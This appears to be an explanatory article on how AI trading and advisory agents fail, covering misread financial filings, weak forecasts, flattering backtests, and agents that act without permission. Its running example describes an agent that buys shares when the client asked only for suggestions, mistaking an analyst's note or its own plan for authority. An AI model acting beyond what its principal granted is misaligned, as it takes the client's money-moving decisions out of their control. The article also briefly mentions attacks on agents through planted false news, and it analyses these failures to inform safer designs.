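# How AI trading and advisory agents fail: factual error, forecasting error and information mistaken for permission to act

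## How a trading or advisory agent turns information into action

A financial agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, reads information about markets and accounts and can act on it, for example by answering a customer or placing an order with a broker. Ordinary software fetches prices and documents for the model and gives it tools, which are functions it can call by name. These include tools that move money as well as tools that only look up information.

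Computers traded long before language models existed. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes agents from two older kinds of program. A conventional trading algorithm executes a strategy fixed in advance. A generative model writes a report or predicts a price when asked, and then stops. An agent keeps watching the market, adapts its strategy as conditions change, and trades towards objectives set by people. The distinction is blurry in practice. For example, the *Agentic Trading overview*, a help page from the American retail broker Robinhood, includes a sample request to buy $100 of a stock every time it falls 2% in a day. A twenty-year-old algorithm could follow that rule, but now the customer can write it as an ordinary sentence, which a language model interprets.

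A trading or advisory agent can state something false, predict badly, or do something nobody allowed. These failures are easy to confuse because all three can end in the same losing trade, but they occur at different steps between information and action.

### One request, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a client connects an agent to a brokerage account and asks it to watch one stock and suggest trades. Weeks later, the company reports quarterly earnings of $1.30 a share, above the $1.10 analysts had expected, and the agent buys 50 shares.

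After the report comes out, the software first gathers what the model will read. Several brokers supply account data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI programs use outside services. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists the tools a connected agent can call. One returns live quotes and the previous close for up to 20 stocks; others return the portfolio's value, the cash available to spend, open positions and past orders. The agent can read all of the customer's Robinhood accounts but can trade in only one, which the customer opens for that purpose. News comes from a feed or a web search. In a step called retrieval, the software also looks up longer documents, here the earnings release and perhaps an analyst's note, and pastes the relevant passages into the model's input.

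The model then writes an analysis. It may note that earnings beat expectations by 20 cents and that shares often keep rising after a surprise of that size. The surprise is a signal, meaning a measurement or piece of news thought to help predict future prices. The analysis is added to the text the model reads at the next step.

Next comes a decision. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, write this step as a function:

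$$\pi(m_d, x_d) = (\alpha_d, q_d, tp_d, sl_d)$$

On trading day $d$, the agent $\pi$ takes in a market snapshot $m_d$ (prices, trading volume, technical indicators) and a body of text $x_d$ (news, social media posts, company fundamentals, sometimes analysts' commentary). It outputs an action $\alpha_d$ (buy, sell or hold), a number of shares $q_d$, a price $tp_d$ at which to sell and take the profit, and a price $sl_d$ at which to sell and cap the loss. This function works well for Wang and Saxena's study of attacks through false news, but it has no separate input for what the client has permitted. The agent's instructions must include any such limit, or other software must enforce it after the decision.

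Last, the model produces structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments, such as which stock, how many shares and what type of order. The surrounding software parses that text and sends the request to the broker. Robinhood's tools include `review_equity_order`, which simulates an order and returns warnings, and `place_equity_order`, which places one. Robinhood's help page warns that an agent can trade without the customer's confirmation if the customer has told it to act without asking. The broker's reply that the order has gone through comes back to the model as more text.

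Everything the agent in the example did before its final tool call could have been what the client wanted. That call made the purchase, but the agent could have used the same research to only recommend it.

### Why a quote, an opinion and an instruction look alike

Conventional trading software stores prices and orders in separate fields, and a program that mixes them up will usually crash or reject the entry. A language model takes a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and continues it. The software running the agent therefore has to join everything into one sequence, called the agent's context: the developer's standing instructions, the client's request, price quotes, retrieved passages, earlier conversation, the model's own notes and, where several models work together, the output of the others.

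Developers label the parts of a model's input and train the model to give a user's request more weight than a sentence on a web page. But the labels are tokens in the same sequence as the text they mark, and the model's learned tendency to follow them can fail.

By the time the agent in the example buys, its context might contain a price quote of $84.10, an analyst's remark that "we would be buyers at this level", a line from the model's earlier analysis ("plan: buy on a strong report") and the client's weeks-old message asking it to watch the stock and suggest trades. Only the client had the right to decide what happens in the account, and the client asked for suggestions. The analyst's remark and the model's plan sound more like permission to buy than the client's message does.

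Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Is Not Authority*, build their whole account of financial agents on this gap. Context can inform a decision about what an agent may do, they argue, but it does not amount to permission. Authority, or permission, is a grant, by someone entitled to give it, to cause a particular effect within a stated scope. The person or firm on whose behalf the agent acts, and who can make such a grant, is the principal; in the example that is the client. A grant can cover a single order, or it can be a mandate, a standing grant that says in advance what the agent may do and under which conditions. (What the law accepts as a grant is a further matter.)

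### What an agent can change

An effect is any change the agent makes in the world, such as buying shares. Tang and colleagues also count customer-facing claims, recommendations, orders and risk-control policies as effects, and each requires a different permission.

A statement gives a customer information, such as what a withdrawal costs, how long it will take, or whether a service is available in their country. It moves no money, but the customer may act on it, and a fee quoted to a customer can bind the firm in a way that the same number in an internal note does not. A recommendation goes further, because it tells a particular person what to do. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a general note about risk becomes personal advice, even if its wording is unchanged, once it appears in a conversation where the customer has just described their portfolio.

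The agent sends an order to a broker or an exchange. Once somebody has taken the other side, the agent cannot cancel the order. It can only trade again, at whatever the price is by then.

An agent can also create a new risk rule, which is the effect outsiders are least likely to think of. Firms limit how much their traders and programs may lose or hold, and an agent may be able to write or alter those limits. Tang and colleagues imagine somebody telling an agent to relax drawdown checks for institutional accounts after hours. (A drawdown is the fall in an account's value from its last peak.) The instruction doesn't specify the period over which to measure the fall, how to establish that an account is institutional, or how to undo the change. An agent could still turn it into a working rule that governed every later order. A bad rule can therefore cause losses beyond those of a single bad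 order, because it lets through orders that nobody had thought of when it was written.

### One model or several roles

The simplest agents make one call to one model. Wang and Saxena attack an agent of this kind, which is about 130 lines of Python around a call to GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. They chose this design partly for speed, because more elaborate ones can take minutes to decide, by which time the news has lost much of its value to a trader.

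Other designs give a single agent a memory. In FinMem, which Aldridge and colleagues describe, a profile sets the agent's risk tolerance and trading style, and a working memory summarises the day's prices and news. Long-term memory has three layers, with daily news in the shallowest, quarterly reports in the middle and annual reports in the deepest. Before each trade, the agent retrieves the memories that seem relevant and combines them with the current state of the market. Memory makes the agent more consistent, but text written for one occasion can appear in its context on another.

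Many research designs divide the work among several models, or several copies of one model with different instructions. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) review 15 academic schemes and describe the common pattern, in which analysts read the data, researchers weigh it, a manager settles on a view and a trader acts. They also distinguish agents that trade from agents that only look for signals and pass them on. In either arrangement, one model's conclusion is the next model's input. An analyst role may write "attractive after earnings", and a manager role may shorten this to "buy". The trader role then receives what looks like an order, although no person has given one.

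One design in the survey by Aldridge and colleagues sends facts and opinions to separate models, and a third model combines their outputs into a trade. This separation should make the agent less likely to mistake a rumour for a fact, but it does not help the agent distinguish either from an instruction, because both feed into the same trading decision.

Most research code does not connect to a market. Seven of the 15 schemes have released their code, and Wang and Saxena found no way to execute orders in any of them. Anyone who deploys such a design has to connect it to a broker, and during 2026 brokers began to offer ready-made connections.

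### What brokers offer in late 2026

Robinhood opened its platform to outside agents in May 2026. The Information reported more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, compared with 27.7 million customers. By 29 September, over 150,000 customers had such accounts, and agents were using Robinhood's tools almost 30 million times a day (Robinhood, 2026), or about 200 times per account. Most of the tools only fetch data, so orders are probably a small share of these uses, but the company gives no breakdown.

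Robinhood customers still hold relatively little money in agent accounts. 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the company's late-October earnings call, reports more than $250 million in these accounts. That is roughly $1,700 per account, based on the September count, and less than 0.1% of the nearly $400 billion that customers hold on the platform. The chief executive, Vlad Tenev, said adoption was accelerating.

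By the time of that call, customers could also run an agent inside the Robinhood app instead of connecting one from outside. By default, the customer must approve each of this agent's trades, but can turn that requirement off. Robinhood has also announced "Loops", which are mandates in the vocabulary above. They turn a strategy into a standing instruction that the agent carries out around the clock.

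Interactive Brokers, which serves more active traders in many countries, moved the same way within months. In June 2026 the firm told clients in *AI That Understands Your Portfolio* that an AI's instructions never became orders until the client submitted them. By late October it was introducing a second mode, Autonomous Trading, in which the AI places orders without approval for each one. The client must first approve and submit at least ten of the AI's trades, of $100 or more each, over two weeks. After that the AI can trade only in a separate partition of the account, with cash the client has moved there, and it cannot borrow or sell short. One of the firm's sample instructions tells the AI to close any stock position that falls 15% below its purchase cost. Clients can revoke access at any time, but this does not automatically cancel pending orders.

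Public.com, another American retail broker, also lets customers activate agents. According to Finder's consumer guide *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*, customers are responsible for checking their instructions before they do so. Finder covers similar products from Webull and SoFi. Webull has a mode in which the agent can research and watch but cannot trade, which would have suited the client in the example.

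Agents that only talk to customers are also in use but draw less attention. Tang and colleagues report that a control they built has handled real customer requests at an unnamed digital-asset platform.

### Three questions about one purchase

Suppose the client's account lets the agent trade without approval for each order, as Robinhood and Interactive Brokers now allow. The 50 shares are in the account, but the client expected a message and wants to know what went wrong.

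A factual error is a claim about the present or past that is false or that the given sources do not support. The agent may have made one by misreading the report. Perhaps the $1.30 included a one-off gain from selling a building, or belonged to a different quarter.

A forecasting error is a prediction whose probabilities were poor given what the forecaster could have known at the time. The agent bought because it expected the price to rise. If the price falls the next day, that alone does not show that the forecast was poor, since a 60% chance of a rise leaves a 40% chance that the price will not rise.

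The client asked only for suggestions. The account settings made an order technically possible, the analyst's note praised the stock, and the agent's own plan was to buy, but none of these authorized the purchase. Tang and colleagues use the term "context-to-authority failure" for cases where an agent causes an effect without authority because it mistakes something in its context for permission. This is one form of overreach, which covers any action beyond what the principal permitted, whatever the cause.

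Even if the earnings figure was right, the forecast was reasonable and the shares went up, the client would still be holding 50 shares when they had asked only for information.

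## Factual error: invented, misread and misattributed financial facts

The agent in the example bought 50 shares after writing that earnings had beaten expectations by 20 cents a share. Anyone with the earnings release could check that claim in a minute or two. Software can check thousands of such claims, so researchers have been able to measure this kind of error in detail.

### False claims and unsupported claims

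Factual errors include false claims and unsupported ones, and a claim can be one without being the other. In June 2020 the German payments company Wirecard announced that €1.9 billion it had counted among its assets probably did not exist. An agent that reported the money from the company's earlier accounts would have made a false claim even though it matched its source.

Suppose a client gives an agent one earnings release and asks how profit compares with two years ago. The release goes back only one year, but the model correctly supplies the older figure from its training data. The claim is true but unsupported. Nobody can confirm it from the release, and a wrong figure would have looked the same.

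Researchers call both faults hallucination, although many are misreadings rather than inventions. *FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) separates intrinsic hallucination, where the output contradicts or misrepresents the documents supplied, from extrinsic hallucination, where a model answers from memory and gets the facts wrong. *K-FinHallu* (2026), a test built on Korean financial conversations, also separates answers that distort the evidence from answers that a model makes up when the documents contain none.

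Most tests on company filings check whether a claim matches the documents, because software can do this much more easily than it can check whether the claim is true. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) labels a claim "verified" if it matches the company's official disclosures, whether or not those disclosures are true.

### Six errors from one passage

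Suppose a filing by a made-up company, Harbour Foods, contains these two sentences: "Revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $412 million, up from $400 million a year earlier. Excluding acquisitions, revenue did not grow." An agent could get them wrong in at least six ways.

| Error | What the agent writes |
|---|---|
| Invented number | Harbour's operating profit was $38 million. |
| Wrong company | Revenue at Pell Foods, a rival, was $412 million. |
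| Wrong period | Harbour's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $412 million. |
| Dropped negation or qualifier | Excluding acquisitions, Harbour's revenue grew. |
| Faulty arithmetic on correct inputs | Revenue rose from $400 million to $412 million, an increase of 12%. |
| Unsupported inference | Shoppers are abandoning Harbour's older brands. |

The last claim might even be true, but the filing gives no reason for the flat sales.

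An agent can also report that a figure is missing when it is available. In a memo on Home Depot that Luo and colleagues examined, the agent wrote three times that the company had not disclosed its comparable sales growth, but the earnings release listed it as 0.8%.

### How the errors arise

A model trained on financial writing learns what a results summary usually contains, and it may invent those details when the source omits them. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) trained Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, further on financial text. They then had it summarize passages that contained no absolute amounts, though some had percentages. The original model invented a sum of money in 0.8% of its summaries, and the retrained versions did so in 90% to 100%. Certain figures, such as "USD 3.3 billion", recurred in summaries of unrelated texts. Extra training on financial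 questions and arithmetic made the problem worse. Leading models are far larger, so these rates probably don't apply to them, but the experiment shows how training can lead a model to invent numbers.

An agent that looks things up may retrieve the wrong passage. Retrieval software commonly turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then fetches the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Sentences about net income and net loss, or about the same risk in 2024 and 2025, use nearly the same words and so get similar numbers. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) sorted 20,682 failures by twenty models. Missing or incomplete passages accounted for 49%, misunderstanding for 45% and invention for 9%, with some overlap.

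A model can take the wrong figure from a filing even when the right page is in its context. A table in a quarterly report often shows figures for this quarter, the same quarter last year and two year-to-date periods side by side, with "in millions" stated once at the top. Nandula (2026), in *Show Your Work*, asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives over the first nine months of 2025. One model quoted the correct line, which held four figures, but answered −2,874 instead of 3,145.

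Nandula required every answer to come with a word-for-word quotation containing the number. Ten small open models still produced 944 wrong answers that met this requirement. In 57% of them, the digits were right but the scale or unit was wrong, such as thousands instead of millions. Another 30% used a number from the correct line but the wrong period or column.

Models can also misattribute one firm's figures. *NumTrace* (2026) describes an agent that reported a total shareholding of 256 shares, when 256 was one firm's holding and the total was 2,854,645. In an example from *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model credited the company Cadiz with another firm's improvement in liquidity, when Cadiz's own cash position had worsened.

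Unless a model uses a calculator or a program, it writes calculations out as text, one token at a time. It can get the arithmetic wrong or set up the wrong calculation. In one FAITH problem, the model must work out how much a property fund paid for a 90% interest in a venture that bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million. A table in the same filing gives an 18.1% share of the venture's debt as $7.2 million, so the venture had borrowed nearly $40 million of the purchase price. The fund paid 90% of the remaining $22.4 million, or $20.2 million. Of the models compared in this case, only Gemini 2.5 Pro reached that answer. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 took 90% of the full purchase price and answered $55.9 million.

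Correct arithmetic can also lead to a false conclusion. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) asked models whether simplified company accounts contained an error. GPT-4.1 added up Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and reported an inconsistency with total current assets of $35.0 billion. The accounts were correct but did not list the other current assets.

GPT-4.1 flagged 41 of 43 clean sets of accounts in this way. Nine of the 14 model runs flagged at least 95% of them, including runs by newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Panda warns that the prompt, a checklist of relationships to test, may have encouraged false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4 raised no false alarms and found every planted error, but stray decimals revealed some of those errors. After Panda rounded the planted figures, the model found 79% of the errors.

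### What tests on company filings have found

In the earlier FAITH study, Zhang and colleagues hid numbers in sentences from the annual reports of 453 large American companies and asked models to restore them from the surrounding text and tables. Claude Sonnet 4 restored 95.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91.9%, and Llama 3.3, a large open model, 37.0%. Fixing Llama's scale errors alone would have raised its score to 57.7%.

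These questions were probably easier than average, because Zhang and colleagues kept only those that three leading models all judged answerable, and the same three were among the models tested. The hardest class, calculations with three or more figures, had just ten questions.

Papers can misreport figures too. On FAITH, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.6% over all the questions and got eight of the ten most complex ones right. Panda instead describes FAITH's best models as falling from 95.6% on simple lookups to near zero on complex calculations.

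Fin-RATE, by Jiang and colleagues, is a harder test, with 7,500 questions on the filings of 43 companies. A third of the questions need only one passage, a third compare companies, and a third follow one company over several years. Human experts correctly answered 92%, 83% and 86% of these three types, respectively. GPT-5, given the relevant passages, scored 43%, 44% and 44%. Fin-R1, a model trained for finance, scored 57% on single-passage questions but only 3% on comparisons between companies.

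The scores understate GPT-5's accuracy because an accurate answer that left out something important did not count as correct. The language models that judged the test found factual errors or contradictions in 15% of GPT-5's answers on single passages, 29% on comparisons and 24% on changes over time. They found them in less than 3% of the experts' answers in each category.

Luo and colleagues tested models newer than GPT-5 on a task closer to an agent's daily work. Four systems, running GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-flash, wrote 1,440 research memos on 30 companies. A checking program split the memos into 77,272 claims and compared each with the filings the system had used. The filings contradicted only 1.2% to 1.8% of each system's claims, but 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim.

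A memo makes dozens of claims, so small error rates add up. If each of $n$ claims is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that a memo contains at least one error is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If errors occurred independently, DeepSeek's error rate of 1.17% and roughly 48 claims per memo would put at least one error in 43% of its memos, close to the 40% observed. GPT-5.5's rate of 1.77% and roughly 63 claims per memo would put one in 68%, but only 37% of its memos had an error. Its errors were clustered, averaging about three per affected memo, so fewer memos had errors but those that did had more of them.

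Human reviewers agreed with 94% of the contradictions in a sample. The paper leaves blank the results of its audit of claims labelled "verified", so the number of errors the program missed is unknown.

With the strongest models, misreading has become a bigger problem than calculation. *DeepFinance* (2026) tests late-2026 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on work from large deals. It reports that the models often select the wrong inputs and then calculate correctly. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) finds the same pattern in financial spreadsheets. When Claude and GPT agents produced wrong final figures, the cause was misreading or poor professional judgment in 85% of attempts and errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet in 13%. For weaker agents, the shares were 52% and 47%. The stronger agents made far fewer building errors, but no fewer misreadings or errors of judgment.

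### How a 20-cent misreading becomes a trade

Suppose the earnings release in the running example reads, "Earnings per share were $1.30, including a gain of $0.20 from the sale of an office building." The agent's summary includes the $1.30 but omits the gain. The analysts' forecast of $1.10 excluded one-off gains. Without the gain, earnings were also $1.10 per share, so there was no surprise.

The agent then values the shares. It multiplies quarterly earnings by four, and multiplies the result by 17, a ratio of price to annual earnings that it takes to be normal for the industry:

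$$1.30 \times 4 \times 17 = 88.40$$

The market price is $84.10. The shares look cheap, and the agent buys. With the building left out, the calculation is

$$1.10 \times 4 \times 17 = 74.80$$

The gain from the building adds a one-time 20 cents a share, bringing the total to $75.00. At that value, the shares look expensive and the agent has no reason to buy.

The agent's arithmetic was correct, but it multiplied the 20-cent misreading by 68, which produced an error of $13.40 a share. If the gain had been five cents, the correct valuation would have been $85.05. This is still above the market price, so the same mistake would not have changed the trade.

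The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) reports a model that began a five-year valuation with revenue of $2,949 million, when the figure in the company's annual report was $2,977 million. The error is under 1%, but it carries into every later year of a forecast that grows from the first year's revenue.

The number of errors is a poor guide to their cost. In one answer from *RiskReason* (2026), the model got 24 of 25 graded fields right but gave the amount a company was allowed to pay out as $2.4 million instead of $0.4 million.

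### Errors that look like good answers

A firm that sends only a model's hesitant answers to a person will miss the errors the model makes confidently. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) measured such errors in three small open models with about 6,100 questions on company filings. Wang called an answer confident if eight further attempts all agreed with it. Depending on the model, 15% to 23% of confident answers were wrong, and these errors made up 5% to 19% of all answers. The largest group of confident errors, 38% to 53%, used the right inputs but calculated wrongly. Another 27% to 38% left out a figure the calculation needed, for example by using the wrong line or period.

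Wang then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the numbers the model computes internally while writing. Given one wrong and one right answer, both confident, the probe identified the wrong one 68% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Of the signals available from outside the model, such as the probability it assigned to its own words, the best single one was right 55% to 63% of the time.

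The internal signal is real but modest. In a pilot over all answers, a probe trained on a model with random weights reached about 63% using only surface features of the text. Probes did clearly worse on a second set of financial questions than on the set they were trained for. Probes also need access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial service don't normally have.

Repeating a request can be even less informative when the task is a summary. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, a study from the bank BNY, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses to each request. In a set of synthetic financial texts with easily confused names, for 99% of the requests that produced a hallucination, all ten responses had the same meaning.

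A second model can also compare the answer with the source. *PHANTOM* (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for such detectors, containing questions on company filings, correct and hallucinated answers, and passages of varying length. In its tests, models without special training had severe difficulty with long passages.

Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, used PHANTOM to find out which errors get through. They had a model write wrong answers of nine kinds and ran a detector on 4,086 usable examples. It judged 80.2% correctly overall, but the share of hallucinations it missed varied widely:

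| Kind of hallucination | Missed by the detector |
|---|---|
| Regulatory claim | 5.3% |
| Number | 6.8% |
| Date or period | 11.1% |
| Name of a company or person | 17.6% |
| Unsupported inference | 26.4% |
| Reasoning error | 38.2% |
| General PHANTOM-style error | 46.8% |

The other two kinds fell in the middle of this range. Within most kinds, answers that differed more from the correct one were harder to catch, and passage length made no difference.

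A revised prompt raised the detector's accuracy to 95.6%, but Chen and colleagues also gave this version the correct answer to compare against, which is not available in real use. A model wrote the errors on request, so the results don't show how often agents make each kind. In the original PHANTOM data, hallucinated answers average 76 words and faithful ones 35, so a detector could do fairly well there by length alone.

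### What retrieval fixes and what it leaves

Retrieval supplies facts that the model never learned, such as yesterday's earnings, and gives a reviewer something to check the answer against. It works only if the search finds the right passages. When GPT-5 had to rely on search in Fin-RATE, its best scores on samples of 500 questions were 26% for questions about single passages, 11% for comparisons between companies and 19% for changes over time. For the comparisons, the top ten results from even the best search method contained less than 10% of the passages needed.

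Even with perfect search, models would still misread what they find. GPT-5 had factual error rates of 15% to 29% in the version of the test that gave it exactly the right passages.

An agent can summarize a retrieved document faithfully and still report something false, because the document itself may be wrong. A company can misstate its accounts, somebody can plant a false news story, and a figure can go out of date after publication. *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (2026) asked models to identify financial texts that had been altered. The models did substantially better when they were also given the original text, and their judgments became unstable without it.

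A second source can expose a false one if the agent notices the conflict. *DeepFinance* found that when a finance chief and an analyst disagreed, agents made little effort to reconcile their claims. Such an agent could have read Wirecard's accounts and the newspaper reports questioning them, quoted both correctly, and still counted the €1.9 billion as cash.

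## Forecasting error: poor predictions, bad luck and flattering tests

Suppose the earnings of $1.30 a share in the running example included no one-off gain, and the agent read every document correctly. It would still have to predict how the share price would move, and it could lose money through a poor forecast or bad luck. Telling a poor forecaster from an unlucky one takes far more trades than most people expect, and the usual tests can make either look skilled.

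### What makes a forecast poor

A complete forecast includes an event, a date and a probability, such as a 60% chance that the shares will close higher a week from now. An agent's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often things happen, so that shares it gives a 60% chance of rising rise about 60% of the time. But an agent that gives every stock the same long-run average chance of rising is well calibrated and still can't help anyone choose between two stocks. Good forecasts are also informative, meaning that events given higher probabilities happen more often.

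A forecast is judged by what the agent could have known at the time. A price drop doesn't count against the forecast if it happened because the company's warehouse burned down the day after the purchase, but it does if the company had already announced that it would issue new shares, causing the drop, and the agent never looked.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, measures calibration and information together:

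$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

Suppose a share price rises in six weeks out of ten, and three agents forecast each week in advance:

| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
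| 60% every week | 0.24 |
| 90% every week | 0.33 |
| 80% in five weeks, four of which bring a rise, and 40% in the other five, two of which do | 0.20 |

The agent that always answers 60% is calibrated but has no information about particular weeks. Its score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Always answering 90% adds an overconfidence penalty of (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09. The last agent is also calibrated, and it scores 0.04 lower than the agent that always answers 60% because its forecasts separate better weeks from worse ones.

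Researchers seldom score trading agents this way, because most agents output an order, not a probability. A 55% chance and a 95% chance can both become "buy", and the probability is lost once another model restates a soft signal as a command. Agents in prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, sometimes state a probability. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) describes an agent that raised its estimate of a Russia–Ukraine ceasefire in 2025 from 15% to 22% within four days. But agents profited there because the price of the "yes" contract rose over the next day, so their profit did not depend on whether a ceasefire followed.

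Most tests therefore measure returns. A return depends on the forecast, but also on how much the agent bought, when it sold, what it paid in fees and how the whole market moved.

### How little one loss proves

Suppose a client is equally likely to have an agent that predicts the direction of a price correctly 55% of the time or one that is right half the time. The client then sees a single losing trade. The better agent is wrong 45% of the time and the other 50%, so the chance that the client has the better agent falls from 50% to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.50), or 47%.

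A hundred trades don't settle the matter either, since a coin-tosser will be right at least 55 times out of 100 with a probability of about 18%. The number of trades needed to tell a 55% hit rate from 50% comes from a standard formula:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.50 \times 0.50} + 0.84\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}}{0.55 - 0.50}\right)^2 \approx 780$$

The 1.96 limits the chance that an agent guessing at random will appear to differ from 50% accuracy, in either direction, to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting an agent that is right 55% of the time. An agent making three trades a week would take five years to make 780 trades.

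Those trades also have to be independent. In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 50 agents on the model Opus 5.5, each with its own simulated account. All 50 bought shares in the chipmaker TSM, including ten that could not communicate with any other agent, and 46 of the 50 bought on the first day. Fifty purchases of one stock at about the same time are much closer to one trial than to fifty.

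Even a reliable hit rate doesn't measure the size of gains and losses. An agent that is right 55% of the time will lose money if its average loss is much bigger than its average gain.

### Four things that look like skill

Five years is too long to wait, so developers usually run a backtest, in which the agent trades on past market data as if it were live. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) describes four things other than skill that can make a backtest's return look good.

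A backtest can give the agent news too early. Companies often publish results after the US market closes at 4 p.m. New York time. Many backtests match headlines to prices by date alone, so they pair a 4:05 p.m. headline with a closing price set five minutes earlier. The simulated agent can then use the news to buy at the old price.

Wang measured the effect with a rule that buys a stock for one day after a headline reports that the company beat estimates or raised its outlook, and bets on a fall after a miss or a cut. In a test on data from 2026 that matched headlines by date and ran trades from one close to the next, the rule earned 32.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent) per trade, or $32 on a $10,000 position. In a second test, which held each headline back until its publication time and started each trade at the next opening price, the rule lost 6.7 basis points per trade. The difference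 came from 178 headlines published after the close. Trades on those headlines earned an average of 103.0 basis points in the first test and lost an average of 8.3 in the second.

A model may also have learned during training what happened in the test period. Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna no market data and asked how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022. It named the right direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. The rank correlation between its guesses and the actual moves was 0.69 (1 is a perfect match in ranking and 0 is no relation). For windows after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, and the margin of error included zero.

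Exposure is the return that anyone would get from holding the same kinds of asset. A portfolio of shares tends to gain when the market rises, however carelessly its owner chose them. Wang separates exposure from selection with a regression on each day's return:

$$r_t = \alpha + \beta_1 M_t + \beta_2 S_t + \beta_3 G_t + \beta_4 W_t + \varepsilon_t$$

The agent's return above Treasury bills, $r_t$, depends on the market ($M$) and on how small companies ($S$), growth companies ($G$) and recent winners ($W$) performed relative to other shares. Each $\beta$ measures how strongly the portfolio moves with one of these four factors, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the day's noise. Alpha ($\alpha$) is the average return that the factors do not explain, so skill at picking stocks would raise it.

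Finally, a single run can be lucky. Language models sample their answers, so the same model can trade differently each time it is run on the same days. In Wang's tests, two runs that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst of six models in 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

### rta-bench-1

In November 2026 Wang published rta-bench-1, a backtest designed to address all four problems. It covers a rising market from January to November 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. Six models traded 56 large American stocks, starting with $100,000. After the close of every fifth trading day, the agent read prices, indicators, its portfolio and up to three recent headlines per stock. Its orders were filled at the next opening price, with costs included. It could hold at most ten stocks.

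Agents traded in each period both with real names and "blind", with companies and dates disguised. The table gives average percentage returns from the blind runs. SPY is a fund that tracks 500 large American companies. The trend-following rule, which uses moving averages of past prices, needs no language model.

| | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8 | −3.7 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3 | −8.4 | +13.7 |
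| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2 | −5.3 | +16.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1 | +0.4 | +25.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4 | +1.4 | +7.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6 | −1.6 | +10.6 |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0 | −5.9 | +67.4 |
| All 56 stocks in equal amounts | +11.4 | −12.4 | +40.1 |
| SPY | +12.1 | −18.6 | +17.2 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat SPY by 19 percentage points in 2022, but that is weak evidence of skill. It had only about half of SPY's sensitivity to the market, and its alpha was −0.5% a year after the regression controlled for all four exposures. The 2020 column should also be read with caution because the 56 stocks are today's large companies, so anyone who bought all of them in 2020 would have been buying companies that later succeeded.

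None of Wang's 91 tests had a statistically significant alpha. If the tests were independent, four or five should have passed the usual threshold by luck. In the median test, exposure made up 78% of the return, counting both gains and losses as positive amounts.

A single run is weak evidence about alpha, however. The typical standard error was 7.2% a year, so even an agent with a very high true alpha of 14% a year would pass the test only about half the time. The average alpha over all runs is better evidence. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, which almost rules out a useful average edge among these agents.

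The individual trades support the same conclusion. Wang compared each of 9,101 buys and sells with SPY over the next five trading days, and half came out ahead. To estimate the effect of chance, Wang replaced the stock in each decision with a random one from the same sector, and repeated this a thousand times. The agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile of these random versions on average, compared with the 50th expected if they had no skill.

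The agents also timed the market badly. They had 69% of their money in stocks at the peak in February 2020, 14% at the bottom in March, and 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

All five models that traded regularly tended to choose stocks with good news, but the news score they were given had almost no relation to the next week's returns (a rank correlation of 0.004). When Wang then took the headlines away from two of the models, their returns changed by −0.3 points on average, with an interval from −3.4 to +2.7.

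These results are less discouraging for the agent in the running example, which expected shares to keep rising after a good earnings report. After good earnings news, shares beat SPY by 0.34% over the next five days, consistent with the slow drift after earnings reports that economists have documented for decades. But this was one of two significant results among 22 kinds of news, and chance alone would produce about one.

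Wang also tested whether future information could leak into the replay. The test replaces all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones and checks whether this changes anything the agent had read by that day. When the chosen days fell at fixed points in the period, the test missed 12 of 48 planted leaks because the agent wasn't trading on those days. It caught all 48 when moved to days when the agent traded.

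Memory mattered less than the recall test suggested. Showing GPT-5.6 Luna the real company names did not improve its forecasts. Across the models, agents that saw the names differed mainly in holding more stock.

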